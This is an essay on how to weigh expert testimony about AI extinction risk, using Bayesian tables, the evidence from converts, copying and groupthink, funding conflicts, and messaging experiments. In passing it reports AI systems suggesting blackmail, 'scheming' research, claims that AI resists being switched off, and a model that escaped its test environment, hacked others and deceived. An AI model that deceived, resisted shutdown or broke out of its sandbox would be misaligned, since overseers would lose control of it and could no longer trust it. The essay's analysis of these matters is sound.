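Checking forecasts against outcomes works for AI benchmark scores but hardly at all for extinction, because years without a catastrophe do little to show whether high or low estimates are more accurate. We therefore have to judge extinction forecasters by their record on other questions, which should count for less the more those questions differ from extinction. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores is relevant to forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, but much less relevant to whether people could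 regain control of it.

Credentials have a similar limit. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can do research on AI models, but no university certifies that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction.

The AI safety community also has its own ways of granting status. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that people who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that a job in alignment isn't enough. This requirement may keep out poor work, but approval from people who already share an outlook is weak evidence that the outlook is correct.

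Outside checks on the research also seem to be rare. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers with such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The result is a reason for caution about the field's findings, but it doesn't suggest that they overstate the risks.

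Navaie also recommends examining every claim that an AI system is safe as though it were false. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to release a system, since wrongly approving one could be disastrous. But it would be a bad rule for estimating the probability of harm, because it deliberately guards more against missing a danger than against raising a false alarm. A safety researcher who used it out of habit when making such estimates would overestimate the risk.

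### A report that would have been the same anyway

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is serious, by some definition you have settled on. You ask someone who has studied the evidence for a year, and they say that it is serious. Bayes' rule gives your new probability:

P(serious given the report) = P(report given serious) × P(serious) / P(report)

Here P(report) is the overall chance of hearing that answer, whether or not the risk is serious. If this person would call a serious risk serious 80% of the time, and would wrongly call a minor one serious 20% of the time, your probability rises to 50%:

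(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50%

Now suppose the person would have said "serious" 95% of the time whatever the evidence showed. Your probability stays at 20%:

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 20%

The table adds a committed sceptic and two people who respond to evidence only slightly. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | Says "serious" if it is | Says "serious" if it isn't | Your probability after "serious" | Your probability after "not serious" |
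|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive to evidence | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Committed believer in the risk | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Committed sceptic | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Nearly committed believer | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Nearly committed sceptic | 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |

A committed sceptic's reassurance deserves as little weight as a committed believer's warning. Neither is evidence for the opposite view, so the believer's warning is no reason to lower your estimate of the risk.

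It is hard to tell who is committed. Refusing to change position in a debate isn't proof, because someone who has already heard all the arguments should not move much when they hear them again. A better test is to ask what evidence would change their mind, and see how they respond when it arrives.

### People who change their minds

In the last two rows of the table, an unexpected answer matters a good deal and an expected one barely matters. This is one reason converts attract attention. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, argues that a genuine change of mind is some evidence that a person has spent more time on a question, taken in new evidence or corrected a mistake. The change counts for more if the person had something to lose by it, and for little or nothing if opportunism or social pressure explains it. The dissertation *On the Epistemic Significance of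 Expert Conversion* (2021) similarly requires that the change seem to be based on evidence and free of cognitive bias.

Bengio's turn to AI safety meets some of these conditions. It can't have been pleasant to conclude that research he helped establish might end in disaster, so his change of mind is better evidence than a warning from someone who has always been worried, though it is still only one case.

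We could learn more from converts if we counted them in both directions. Woodard retells a story about the ancient sceptic Arcesilaus, who was asked why pupils from other schools went over to Epicurus but Epicureans never left. He replied that men may become eunuchs, but a eunuch never becomes a man. As his reply suggests, people can move in only one direction for reasons other than the truth of the doctrine. Nobody seems to have made this count for AI risk, where a famous scientist who starts to worry makes the news but a safety researcher who stops worrying may simply change jobs.

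### Copying

A second person's agreement should change your view further only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first person been wrong. Suppose the responsive person in the table has raised your probability to 50%, and a second person now agrees with them.

| Second person | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally responsive, studied the evidence separately | 80% | 20% | 80% |
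| Read the first person's reasons and looked for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows the first person | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Goldman calls the follower a "non-discriminating reflector". A thousand such followers would still leave you at 50%. They needn't be servile or stupid, and may not even know the first person, since two people who rely on the same book can both reflect its author. For this reason, Goldman denies that a novice should always side with the larger group. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

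*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how close networks, web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the AI safety community. In their account, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Transformer adds that researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends, partners and former colleagues at the same few organisations, and warns that groupthink there can be mistaken for truth.

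*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of co-author links were between people in the same field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. This is good evidence that the fields are separate, but specialists usually write with others in their own field, and co-authors don't necessarily share opinions. The analysis also leaves out forum posts and preprints, where many members of the safety community publish.

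People who are less worried about these risks also form close networks. Ethics researchers mostly write with each other, and superforecasters are a small community who discuss their forecasts. Opinions on both sides should therefore count as fewer independent views than the number of people who hold them. Nobody knows how many fewer, because no survey has measured how far its respondents' estimates come from the same sources.

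### Whether they agree enough

The safety leaders' estimates in February 2026 ran from 5% to 95%, and those of Carlsmith's reviewers varied even more. The median of such answers doesn't describe a shared view. In its reply to critics, AI Impacts accepts that when experts' predictions vary this much, the average expert must be fairly inaccurate. It adds that this doesn't show whether their combined judgement is good.

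People can also agree with the same statement without agreeing on the risk. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent for someone who thinks the risk is 2% and that others exaggerate it, but either figure alone would be misleading.

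Disagreement doesn't make the estimates worthless, and how much they should move you depends on where you start. In a model by Lehrer and Wagner, which Goldman discusses, you average your own view with other people's, giving each a weight. Suppose you give a weight of 20% to a group whose estimate is 5%. If you began at 0.1%, you should move to about 1.1%, and if you began at 10%, you should move to 9%:

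0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%

The first person's estimate rises more than tenfold, while the second person's hardly changes. The result depends on the weight given to the experts, and Goldman objects that the model gives extra influence to followers who merely repeat a leader. But staying at 0.1% requires giving the experts almost no weight, which is hard to justify without a much better source of information.

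### Who pays for the surveys

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference may be because companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Even so, readers can reasonably ask who paid for research before deciding how much to trust it.

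Scientific American reported this kind of objection to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts had received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which have both supported work on existential risk from AI, and some researchers suspected that the effective altruism movement had influenced the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen.

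Katja Grace replied that views within AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts also says it has little reason to please its funders, because funding for such surveys has been easy to find. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please funders.

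This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts adjusted its results for money. It is less convincing against the worry that funders choose researchers who already find extinction interesting, and so never need to pressure them. That choice can affect which questions a survey asks and which results reach the headlines, but it can't easily determine what 2,778 researchers answer, and readers can inspect the wording of the questions. The funding makes a similar survey from an organiser without these ties desirable, but it is a poor reason to ignore the existing one.

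In 2022 Grace also sent the invitation under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, or with none. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9%. This suggests that the logos did not attract many sympathisers, although Grace says it was not a careful experiment, because she varied other parts of the invitation at the same time.

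### Who gains from warnings and from reassurance

Critics accuse AI company leaders of warning about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, or to obtain rules that would hold back their rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump make a version of this charge, saying that "doomers" promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

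The accusers have interests too, since they are backed by companies that would benefit from lighter regulation, and reassuring people about AI can be as profitable as alarming them. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also warned of catastrophic risks, so the same company can have reasons both to reassure and to warn.

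We can't tell from a company leader's conflict of interest whether the leader is overstating or understating the risk. It is best to give little weight to both warnings and reassurances, and more to acts that go against the company's interests, such as delaying a profitable product.

Safety researchers face a similar charge, because their jobs depend on somebody thinking the risk is real. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A researcher who stopped believing in the risk might lose a salary and a circle of friends.

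One reply is that most of these people probably took the job because they were already worried, so the salary can't explain how they came to their view. It could still explain why they keep it. Another reply is that people who build AI models also have jobs to protect, which depend on governments letting the work continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. He sees a real risk that many are instead too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. If so, self-interest may make some safety researchers sound less worried than they are.

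Transformer's article criticises the influence on the field of a small circle of donors, including Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder. Criticism of one's own funder is more informative than praise, for the same reason that a warning is more informative when it comes from a sceptic.

Paid publicity deserves the least weight of all, and a video's popularity is mainly evidence of what people click on. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an episode of YouTube presenter Hank Green's science channel got 1.8 million views with sponsorship from the nonprofit ControlAI. Green himself leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Another YouTuber, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and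 it then reached 10 million views.

### Discounting a person without dismissing the argument

All these discounts apply to testimony, meaning cases where we believe something because a particular person says so. An argument can be judged without relying on the person who makes it. If a safety researcher claims that AI systems will resist being switched off, anyone with access to the systems can test them, and the researcher's salary won't affect the result. A company scientist's argument that current methods will never produce dangerous AI can also be judged on its merits.

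Transformer describes a criticism that handles this well. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour. They noted that the scheming papers come mostly from a small, close-knit set of authors who may be prone to see what they fear. The critics take the risk seriously, and they used this concern to argue for more rigorous experiments.

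Testimony and argument are hard to separate in practice. Many premises are too technical for an outsider to check, so accepting them means trusting somebody. A person who has something to gain may also give only true premises and leave out the inconvenient ones, so it makes sense to look harder for counterarguments missing from their case.

Goldman suggests that a novice who can't judge the arguments can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. This is a weak sign in debates about AI risk if, as Sempere argues, people worried about the risk have developed their case much more thoroughly than sceptics have.

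### Experiments on the messenger

There is little evidence on whether people trust a given source about AI catastrophe, which is a separate question from whether they should. Most studies vary the message but not the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. At the Harvard event with Nate Soares, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to his reputation and how much to his arguments.

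Of the texts Field assigned at random in his experiment, readers found the one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, the most plausible and convincing. But the texts also differed in content and each had few readers, so this is very weak evidence that Russell's standing helped.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reports that the revised script had a sizeable persuasive effect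 on both groups.

This suggests that a concrete event persuades people more than a famous person does, at least when that person sells AI. But Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random, changed other parts of them between rounds and gives no figures for the effect. Participants in the first round also supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so believing the messenger may have little effect on people's support for policies.

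Agreement among scientists seems to influence public opinion somewhat. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus made people think that scientists agreed, which in turn increased support for AI research. The messages were about beneficial AI, though, and a message that scientists agree about a danger might work differently.

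*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment from China whose design fits the question best. In April 2026, 635 adults each looked at a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. Zhang randomly varied whether the post came from scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system, and measured how credible people found it and how much they feared AI. The published description of the data gives no results. With two kinds of risk and six sources, each version had only about 53 readers, so the experiment could easily miss a modest difference, such as one between a scientist and an AI company.
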